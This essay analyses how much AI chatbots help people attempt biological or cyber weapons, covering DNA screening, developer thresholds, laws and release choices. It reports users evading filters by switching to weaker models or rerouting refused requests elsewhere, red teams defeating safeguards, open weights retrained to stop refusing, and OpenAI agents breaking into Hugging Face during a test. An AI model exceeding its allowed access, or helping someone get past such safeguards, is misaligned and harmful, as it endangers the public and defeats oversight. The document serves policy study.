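However, the policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. It therefore misses the lone novice with a chatbot, the kind of person most uplift trials are meant to represent, unless suppliers choose to screen everyone. NTI quotes the hope that agencies will apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but finds nothing in the text to enforce this. It wants Congress to merge two pending bills into one law that covers every supplier selling to customers in the United States or abroad.

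*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in Science, quotes scientists who welcome the policy but point to other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says some key wording is vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop machines don't cover machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

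Screening outside the United States matters too, because DNA is easy to post across borders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep their American customers, and describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's proposed goals for 2030 are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if suppliers met both goals, up to a fifth of them might still not screen.

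AI could weaken this barrier in two ways. Digi24 describes an MIT experiment in which students with no scientific background spent less than an hour with chatbots, whose answers included companies that might not check orders carefully. This help is useful to a novice, but universal screening would remove most of its value. Gammack also warns that AI can help design sequences that look less like anything in the databases. That mainly helps people who already know a good deal of biology.

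### Novices or people with some training

People who worry most about novices point to how many there are. The United States has more than 300 million people and perhaps 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause mass death, there would be about 300 such people in the general population and 0.2 among doctoral biologists. A willing biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a willing novice for the two groups to pose the same total risk.

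The gap in ability could well be that large for a difficult project. Many people also fall in between. American institutions award more than 130,000 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences a year, which amounts to some 2 million graduates over two decades. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Group | Willing people | Success rate without the model | With the model | Expected successes without | With |
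|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Biology graduates | 2 | 1% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Doctoral biologists | 0.2 | 10% | 12% | 0.02 | 0.024 |

The novices have by far the largest relative gain, a factor of ten, but the graduates account for most of the extra successes. If the novices' rate with the model were 0.02 per cent instead of 0.01, the novices would account for most of them. No trial could distinguish 0.01 per cent from 0.02, so the argument from numbers can't settle which group matters most.

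The table is also based on the assumption that the same share of people in every group is willing to attack, which may be wrong. Skilled people have more to lose and often work beside colleagues who might notice suspicious behaviour, but some have attacked anyway. The FBI concluded that a senior scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, although he died before any trial. Aum Shinrikyo's members also included trained specialists.

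Those who worry more about trained people than novices argue that trained people can use a model's knowledge sooner, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Many lack only one or two pieces of what they need, and the earlier example of a single hard step shows that this is when a little help makes the most difference. On this view, uplift to trained people is an early warning, and a developer that waits for novices to succeed in a laboratory will recognise the risk too late.

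Lentzos's position is close to this. According to Digi24, experts see a more immediate risk in organisations that already have the resources to develop biological weapons, and Lentzos says that AI amplifies these organisations' existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. Pačesa is more sceptical and thinks that AI makes little difference to someone who already has the materials and facilities. They could both be right about different people, because AI doesn't help a laboratory with problems it has already solved but might help with the unsolved problems that even an excellent laboratory has.

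Governments have their own reason to worry about skilled users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. However, national security specialists surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology saw the chief threat as a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled actors and states, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Of the more than 100 specialists surveyed, 70 per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. That figure measures opinion, and it combines people who see the danger now with people who only expect it.

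Trials that directly compare experts and novices give little guidance on which group AI helps more. Experts seemed to gain more than novices in OpenAI's planning exercise and less in RAND's trial of computer attacks, but neither result was firm. Anthropic tested doctoral-level biologists only on written work, and no published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained people in the laboratory.

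Experts are harder to study than beginners, partly because they differ so much. Researchers can treat 150 beginners as roughly alike, but a recent graduate and a professor with 20 years' experience may have little in common. A crossover design avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Everyone does one task with the model and a similar one without it, and half start with the model and half without it. The two tasks have to be equally hard, though, and people may learn something from the first that helps with the second. Since most experts would probably succeed eventually, such a trial should also measure how long they take and how many attempts they need.

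### What Anthropic found among its own users

The best public account of suspect biological work with a chatbot is about trained people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have served either medicine or weapons. In all five, the users had got round Anthropic's ban on access from certain countries. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and withholds their names, institutions and countries. Engadget's headline, "Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research", therefore overstates the evidence.

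The amount of help varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

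Two further cases involved the computer-aided design of toxins, largely for medical purposes. The filters let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were specialists working on something new.

In the remaining case, the filters blocked requests from a platform that served dozens of researchers, some with links to military institutions. The platform's developer responded by sending refused requests to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days. One company's refusal may therefore do little to reduce the total risk if a comparable model elsewhere will answer.

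These cases suggest that skilled people want this help and will go to some trouble to get it. They are much weaker evidence of how common such use is. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which are unlikely to include a novice who asked an openly dangerous question and was refused. A wider search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. No one measured what the same scientists would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is making biological threats imminent.

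The same investigation found clearer intent in a case involving conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles. Its members already had hardware and some expertise, which fits Lentzos's description of AI as an amplifier. They test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude to explain the failure.

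## How developers and laws set thresholds for uplift

The scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases were specialists, but the company had built many of its filters to stop people with far less skill. That priority comes from its capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Large developers mostly define their biology thresholds by what a model could do for someone without specialist training.

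### The wording at four developers

The table compares thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's wording comes from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The rest comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025.

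| Developer and threshold | Whom the model helps | With what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | "Significantly" |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools of 2021 |
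| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | People with low to medium resources | Set scenarios, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon of any of the four types | "Material" uplift beyond other public research or tools |

Anthropic's threshold covers a biology graduate, and OpenAI's probably does too. Amazon's wording could also cover a graduate, but Amazon excluded people with a relevant degree when it tested its model. If graduates account for most of the extra danger, as in one of the invented examples in the previous section, Amazon's trial would have missed it. Google DeepMind classifies people by resources instead of education, so its threshold could include a poor professor but exclude a rich beginner.

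None of the four gives a number for how much help is too much. Only Amazon requires that the person could succeed "reliably". Gupta and colleagues found the same when they compared developers' frameworks from 2023 to 2025. The word "reliably" makes a big difference. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, most people would call that tenfold increase significant help, but the novice would still have a 99 per cent chance of failing and so could not reliably make a weapon.

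OpenAI and Amazon also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI's is fixed at 2021, before chatbots were common, so small improvements add up from one model to the next. But once one model has passed the threshold, nearly every later one will too, and the threshold no longer helps OpenAI tell them apart. Amazon's starting point moves as better tools become public.

Some developers have a second, higher threshold for skilled users. Anthropic's is called CB-2. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the work using laboratory equipment without human intervention.

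### Turning the words into a test

Amazon's trial shows how much measurements of uplift depend on the details of the test. Gupta and colleagues set three criteria besides the test for material uplift described earlier. Two of these were that experts rate at least 10 per cent of the model-assisted plans as expert-level, and that more than 70 per cent of the plans involve practical technical instruction from the model. The model met both for all four types of weapon, so neither criterion showed which type posed the greatest danger.

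The third criterion was reliability. The researchers compared the experts' estimates of success with how far past plots had got. Of 89 known biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent, 23 led to its use, so they set the threshold for delivering a biological weapon at 26 per cent. Three of 42 radiological plots got that far, which gave a threshold of 7 per cent. A plan with a 10 per cent chance of delivery would therefore count as reliable if it were radiological but not if it were biological. Past plots are a sensible basis for a standard, but this method sets lower thresholds for weapons that plotters less often managed to use.

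The researchers also had to combine the views of two panels. Technical experts put the biological plans' average chance of causing mass casualties at 2.6 per cent, and operational experts put it at 19.6 per cent. Gupta and colleagues used the lower estimate, which kept biology below the 4 per cent threshold, but the average of the two (about 11 per cent) would have exceeded it. The overall verdict would have been the same, because the biological plans showed no material uplift. In a closer case, the choice of estimate could decide whether a developer adds safeguards.

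### Three decisions

In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having passed CB-1, its threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Anthropic released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic conceded that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and said that it had "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as if they did. It added that it may discuss a threshold in less detail once the safeguards for crossing it are in place. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of an earlier card, describes a broader change in Anthropic's policy, which since February 2026 has put less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on the overall risk. This lets the company avoid arguing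 over a question that wouldn't change what it does, but it leaves everyone else with less evidence about how much its models help novices.

The second answer needed more support, because it let Anthropic avoid treating the model as a substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic mainly compared Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly in its tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. This is a good argument if a team of biologists could not make up for those weaknesses, but a team with some expertise might catch mistakes that would defeat a team without it.

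Comparisons like this also depend on the earlier judgement being right. In June, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. Its *Claude Fable 5* called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If a model is already close to the threshold and each new one is only slightly better, a later model could cross it without the developer ever seeing a large change.

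In July 2025, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer, as High risk for biology as a precaution. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but switched on the safeguards for that level anyway. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help its threshold described, so it released the model with stronger protections.

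In the third decision, in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model can reach that level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Neither criterion mentions novices, but a user who only has to state a goal needs hardly any know-how.

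Public tests don't show whether Astra fits either description, because Irregular and AISI may mean different things by "hardened target." The Critical label was burdensome to accept because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during a Critical model's development as well as before its release.

### Acting on proof or on doubt

These decisions reflect two rules. A developer can add safeguards once a study has shown that a model gives too much help, or it can add them unless a study has ruled this out. The rules can lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is unclear.

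In the Active Site trial, the pooled estimate was that AI multiplied novices' success rate at a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a developer had decided in advance to tolerate no more than a doubling, this result would not have ruled out a larger increase, because the interval extends above 2.

Under the first rule, the developer would act only if the whole interval were above 2. It isn't, so the developer would do nothing. Under the second rule, the developer would have to add safeguards unless the whole interval were below 2. The interval extends to 2.62, so the developer would have to add them, even though the model and the data are the same.

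| Interval for the risk ratio | Act once more than a doubling is shown | Act unless more than a doubling is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.7 (invented) | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| 0.74 to 2.62 (Active Site) | Nothing required | Safeguards required |
| 0.2 to 10 (an invented tiny trial) | Nothing required | Safeguards required |
| 2.3 to 4.1 (invented) | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

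The third row shows how the rules affect a developer's incentives. Under the first rule, a developer that would rather not add safeguards has no reason to pay for a bigger trial, because a small, imprecise one almost never proves anything. Under the second, an inconclusive result counts against the developer, so a company that believes its model is safe has a reason to collect better data. It could still evade the rule by choosing a generous limit after seeing the results, so the limit has to be set beforehand.

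Collecting enough data to settle the matter would be expensive. By a rough calculation, a trial with about 500 people instead of 153 would narrow the interval to between 1 and 2 if the estimate stayed at 1.42. That would be barely enough to show some benefit and rule out more than a doubling. The researchers would probably also need more tasks, because part of the uncertainty comes from how much the effect varies between tasks.

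The case for waiting until uplift is shown is that safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5's first biological filters blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an update in August cut those mistaken blocks by about 85 per cent. Until then, the filters hindered students and medical researchers because of a risk that nobody had measured precisely. A developer that had to act on every harm it could not rule out would restrict almost every capable model, and some users would switch to a model with weaker protection, as the operator in one of Anthropic's misuse cases did with refused requests.

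When this rule fails, however, a dangerous model is in use before anyone has the evidence to act. The delay could be long, because a trial takes months and good safeguards take months more. Amazon's version of the rule makes it more likely that a real gain will be missed, because it requires a significant gain both when people write a plan and when they revise one. If each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64 per cent of the time. Amazon had a good reason to require both, since this guards against false alarms, and it did act on the radiological result.

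The argument for the second rule is that the two mistakes are not equally bad. A developer can loosen an overcautious filter in weeks, as Anthropic did, but cannot undo an attack. The size of that difference matters more than whether a result is statistically significant. If the Active Site estimate is uncertain by about the same factor in both directions, there is roughly a 14 per cent chance that the true ratio is above 2. Safeguards that prevented all the resulting harm would then be worth having if that harm cost, on average, more than about seven times as much as the safeguards. If they prevented only half of it, the harm would have to cost more than about 14 times as much.

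This average has to account for how few people would attempt an attack and how many other things could stop them, so the 14 per cent is not the chance of a disaster. But even a fairly low chance of a weapon that could kill thousands of people can outweigh the harm of blocking some homework questions. Precaution seems the better rule for severe biological harm, as long as developers keep measuring how much their safeguards hinder legitimate users and relax them when the evidence allows. The argument for precaution is weaker where the worst outcome is smaller or easier to reverse.

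### Three legal approaches

American law contains neither rule. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that sets out their own thresholds. The framework must address the catastrophic risks that the law defines. One is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, by "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

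The definition is based on the quality of the help, whether the recipient is a novice or a professor. It excludes information already public in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (the law's term for a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse an answer because a rival's chatbot also gives it, though Amazon's wording might allow that. The exception is hard to apply to weak tacit knowledge. If a model combines hints from a dozen public forum posts into one clear instruction that wasn't itself public, a court might have to decide whether the instruction is similar enough to the posts.

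For computer attacks, SB 53 covers a model that acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. That part of the definition excludes an attack in which a novice types each command on a chatbot's advice. The case of the low-skilled attacker who gave agents vague instructions and breached 14 companies is harder to classify, because the attacker started the work but may have supervised very little of it.

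New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's, with a similar definition of catastrophic risk and duty to publish a framework. The amended law doesn't set a level of uplift for novices either.

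The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, refers more directly to people who lack skills. The risks it requires developers to assess include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" who want to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it has similar wording for computer attacks. It also covers increases in the harm attackers could do, so help to already skilled people counts too. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

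Developers who sign the code agree to define risk levels by what a model can do and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. They have to allow for the possibility that their tests did not show a model's full ability. The code comes closer than either of the two American laws to requiring developers to act on doubt, although each developer still decides how wide its margin should be.

### Who checks the result

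Developers write their own thresholds, choose most of the tests and decide whether a model has passed. Anthropic says it ran most of Opus 5's evaluations itself. A company that finds its model dangerous may have to delay a release or limit what customers can do with it, so it has a reason to interpret weak evidence in its own favour.

Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the novel-weapons threshold among the parts of its policy that the company had updated. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of changes to companies' documents, an earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the newer one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, and it may have been one, but the new wording looks harder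 to meet because a model could give a team of ordinary experts a great deal of help without replacing a world-leading one.

On the other hand, the companies have several times classified their own models as above a threshold without proof that the models had reached it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. This is hard to explain if they report whatever suits them. It is less reassuring when the safeguards already exist and the classification adds little work, as with CB-1 by 2026. Outside checks are therefore most useful for judgements that save a developer trouble, such as a finding that a model has not reached CB-2.

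Outsiders can check some of this using only published documents. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* did so for Mythos 5.1 and questioned how heavily Anthropic's conclusion depended on labor-intensive evaluations. To the reviewers' knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Such a review can identify gaps in an argument, but it cannot show whether a developer's graders were too harsh or its testers used poor prompts.

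For that, outsiders need access to the model itself before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's external evaluators. In the system card, Anthropic reports that external testing supported its conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research, which is a separate question from help with weapons. A statement that outsiders tested a model is informative only if it includes what they tested and what they found.

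AISI has more people and money for testing AI models than most testers do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence services. AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. AISI shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. The result shows that specialists can get past the safeguards, but not how long a novice would need. The team also could not run a trial with hundreds of novices in the short time between a model's completion and its release.

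The laws differ on whether developers must use outside evaluators. Developers who sign the EU code agree to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. California requires developers to disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to involve any.

Britain announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. Hindustan Times reports that one of the lab's aims is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. According to the government's description, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. That could reduce the harm from an attack regardless of how much a chatbot had helped the attacker, but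 the description doesn't include testing whether models help novices.

The lab would also be in an awkward position to judge these companies. The government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have together committed up to £200 million, mostly as computing power, credits for using their models and technical support. The lab will be an independent non-profit with its own scientific advisers, and its access to the companies' most capable models could be useful for testing. But if it found that one of those models had crossed a threshold, it would be criticising a company that supplies many of its resources.

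Testing remains AISI's job. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes it as the best-funded government agency that focuses on regularly evaluating the most advanced models, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that it will receive another £120 million. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so this would pay for more than 80 trials of the same size. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to prevent a government from measuring uplift itself, but it would also need skilled laboratory staff and developers willing to hand over a model early enough for the result to affect the model's release.

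## Choosing how widely to release a capable model

A developer that believes its model has crossed a threshold has to decide who may use it. It can keep the model for its own staff, offer it to vetted users, open it to the public with refusals and monitoring, or publish the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download. Some developers combine these options. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users, and it did the same with version 5.2.

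### Internal use only

Restricting a model to a company's own staff keeps its know-how from outside novices, but also from medical researchers and the people who defend computer networks. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Claude Fable 5 by weeks or months. It chose to launch with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, so that people in other fields could start using the model.

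A company that keeps a model internal can release it at any time, but internal use still carries some danger. A thief who copied the weights would have the model permanently, without the company's filters. Agents can also do damage without a malicious user. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and built a new test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

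### Vetted users

Vetting lets a developer judge a request partly by who is asking. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for example, requires applicants to prove who they are and who they work for, and their research must fit their institution's mission. The institution must vouch that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. If it suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

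A complete beginner working alone would struggle to meet these conditions. So would some people with good reasons for asking, such as an amateur in a community laboratory or a scientist at a small college with no compliance staff.

OpenAI also offers a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only to approved users. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists laboratory troubleshooting among its uses, so approved organisations can get the kind of help that VCT, the virology test, measures. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April for business customers in the United States. Regardless of how careful they were, eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait almost five months, until September.

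Anthropic runs separate schemes for security teams and life scientists. The life sciences scheme relaxes the biology safeguards but leaves the others in place, so a vetted biologist gets no extra help with computer attacks. At first, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers and security teams could apply for the newer model.

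OpenAI limited Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that they include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the group includes any small water or power companies, which may have few security staff and much to gain from access.

Vetting is better at keeping out novices than at catching a trained person with a respectable job and bad intentions. The developer may also know who holds an account without knowing who is using it. In one of Anthropic's misuse cases, for example, a single platform passed on requests from dozens of researchers. OpenAI's terms allow it to suspend an organisation at its sole discretion, and Anthropic by default keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. These measures can stop further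 help but can't take back advice a user has already read.

### Public access with refusals and monitoring

When a filter on Fable 5.1 detects a restricted request, it usually passes the request to a less capable Opus model. The table follows the description in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

| Request | Fable 5.1, for the public | Mythos 5.1, for vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary biology and medical questions | Answers, with some mistaken blocks | Answers |
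| Research and development in the life sciences | Passes to an Opus model | Answers for approved life scientists |
| Looking for flaws in a program's source code | Answers | Answers |
| Writing code that exploits a flaw, or testing a network by attacking it | Passes to an Opus model | Looser limits for approved security teams |

A novice can therefore still get basic laboratory advice from Fable, and whatever answers the Opus model gives to other questions. The substitute for biology questions is Opus 5, which is weaker than Fable but still capable. It came out more than a year after Claude Opus 4, the model Active Site's novices used. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, and no published trial shows how much a novice could learn from it.

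OpenAI draws a similar line for computer security. The public version of Astra reviews code for flaws and repairs them, but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A novice who finds a flaw with Astra's help would still have to turn that flaw into an attack.

These refusals have become harder to get round. On OpenAI's own set of requests designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5 per cent chance of succeeding, someone would have about an even chance of getting through within eight attempts. But real attempts aren't independent, and each one gives the company more activity to notice. OpenAI says it compares activity across conversations for high-risk users and refuses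 a wider range of requests from their accounts.

AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. It also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart. That is encouraging, since most novices can't do hours of specialist work. However, if a specialist publishes a method, many novices can use it until the company blocks it.

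Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, the gap between their scores is a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce its usefulness to legitimate users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 55.8. For version 5.2, the gap on a test of scientific research was only 0.7 points. These are averages, and the effect varies widely between users. Most people lose almost nothing, while a virologist may lose nearly all of the stronger model's help. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The same month, it opened 10,000 free and discounted subscriptions to researchers, as announced in *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026). The subscriptions don't solve the problem for biologists if the model they need passes their questions to a weaker one.

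pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 came out and they learned that it rerouted some questions. OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may interrupt work with no obvious connection to security, especially during long agent runs.

Besides adjusting its filters, a developer can withdraw a hosted model. In the summer of 2026, when US export controls covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable, then restored it to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. DIGIT reports that Anthropic also prepared to restore Fable 5 worldwide once the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic acted for legal reasons, but a company could also withdraw a model after discovering that it helped novices more than expected.

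### Why troubleshooting is hard to filter

A student whose cells have died three times may ask what to change before the next attempt, and an attacker growing the same cells would ask the same thing. If their messages are identical, a filter that uses only the text cannot allow one and block the other.

Anthropic points out that legitimate and dangerous research can involve the same work. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Skilled attackers can also present a dangerous project as ordinary research. Anthropic's filter therefore works mainly by subject. It follows written rules about what to allow, and also blocks some questions that are very likely harmless as a safety margin. The August update narrowed that margin, but the filter continued to block virology, toxicology and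 molecular design.

Attackers are also extremely rare among the people who ask, so most of the questions that even a good filter blocks will come from innocent users. Suppose attackers send 10 of every million biology questions, and a filter catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It would block nine questions from attackers and about 10,000 from other people. Cutting the wrongful blocks by 85 per cent would leave about 1,500, and attackers would still have sent fewer than one in 100 of the blocked questions. A single block is therefore a poor reason to suspect anyone, and a developer has to look for patterns over time or know more about the user.

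A subject filter works best at blocking help with failures that occur only in specialised, dangerous work. It does little about contamination or a badly set instrument, because those problems occur in every teaching laboratory, and a developer whose model refused to discuss them would lose most of its biology users. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, filters will be less effective against that path than against projects that need a virologist's judgement.

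Computer security has the same difficulty. An administrator repairing a network and an intruder exploring it may paste in the same error message. Blocking the final product, such as working attack code, partly avoids this problem because a developer doesn't have to guess the user's motive. But professional testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, then can't get that code from the model either unless someone vets them.

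### Open weights

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its partners control, where they can filter answers, monitor use and close accounts. None of these controls apply to an open-weight model that someone has downloaded to their own computer. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but people can retrain it to stop refusing and share the altered copy. A novice then only has to find an altered copy. Deleting the original download page would not remove copies people have already downloaded.

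In principle, the novice can then get all the knowledge the model contains, and no company sees the questions. But the largest models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a hosting firm, which could apply its own filters. Some beginners would also find it harder to set up a model than to use a chatbot, although another model can help them do it.

Legitimate users often benefit from an open release and lose nothing by it. A hospital can analyse records without sending them to an outside company, a laboratory can adapt the model to its own instruments, and safety researchers can study the model's internals. Open weights are also available to the amateurs and small institutions that vetting tends to leave out. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer cannot withdraw it and can only hold back the next one.

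Open-weight models also limit how long other developers' restrictions work. In December 2025, AISI reported, using external data, that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to eight months and that the gap had narrowed over two years. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months. If that lag also holds for dangerous know-how, a novice refused by a hosted model today could get similar help from a downloaded model in about four months, unless the developers of open-weight models restrict it too.

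For example, OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. An open-weight model with similar abilities would arrive in January 2027 if the lag were four months, or in May if it were eight. The new American rules on screening DNA orders might partly make up for its release, but they don't take full effect until October 2027, at least five months after either date.

The lag may differ for particular skills, because estimates like Epoch AI's use general measures of ability. On AISI's simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model less than seven months older. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for laboratory troubleshooting. A model can match others on mathematics and coding while knowing less virology, especially if its developer chose the training data carefully.

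The way companies release hosted models can shorten the lag. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that some groups do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that they can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. The company has made Fable 5.1 harder to distill. Keeping the most dangerous answers out of the public version also helps, because nobody can train a model on answers they never received.

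A delay of four months has a small direct benefit. If some new ability would lead to one successful attack every ten years on average, delaying it by four months would prevent about a thirtieth of an attack. What people do with the time matters more, and in software they can do a lot. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. If they fix the flaws and users install the update first, a later open-weight model can't exploit them on those machines. Four months allows less progress in biology, where a new vaccine or a national screening system usually takes longer, and in industrial plants that can't easily shut down to update their controllers.

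### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

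The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on as much as 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times the amount withstood by models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed. This is important for open weights because every copy of the model keeps the protection. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by an agent with a search tool.

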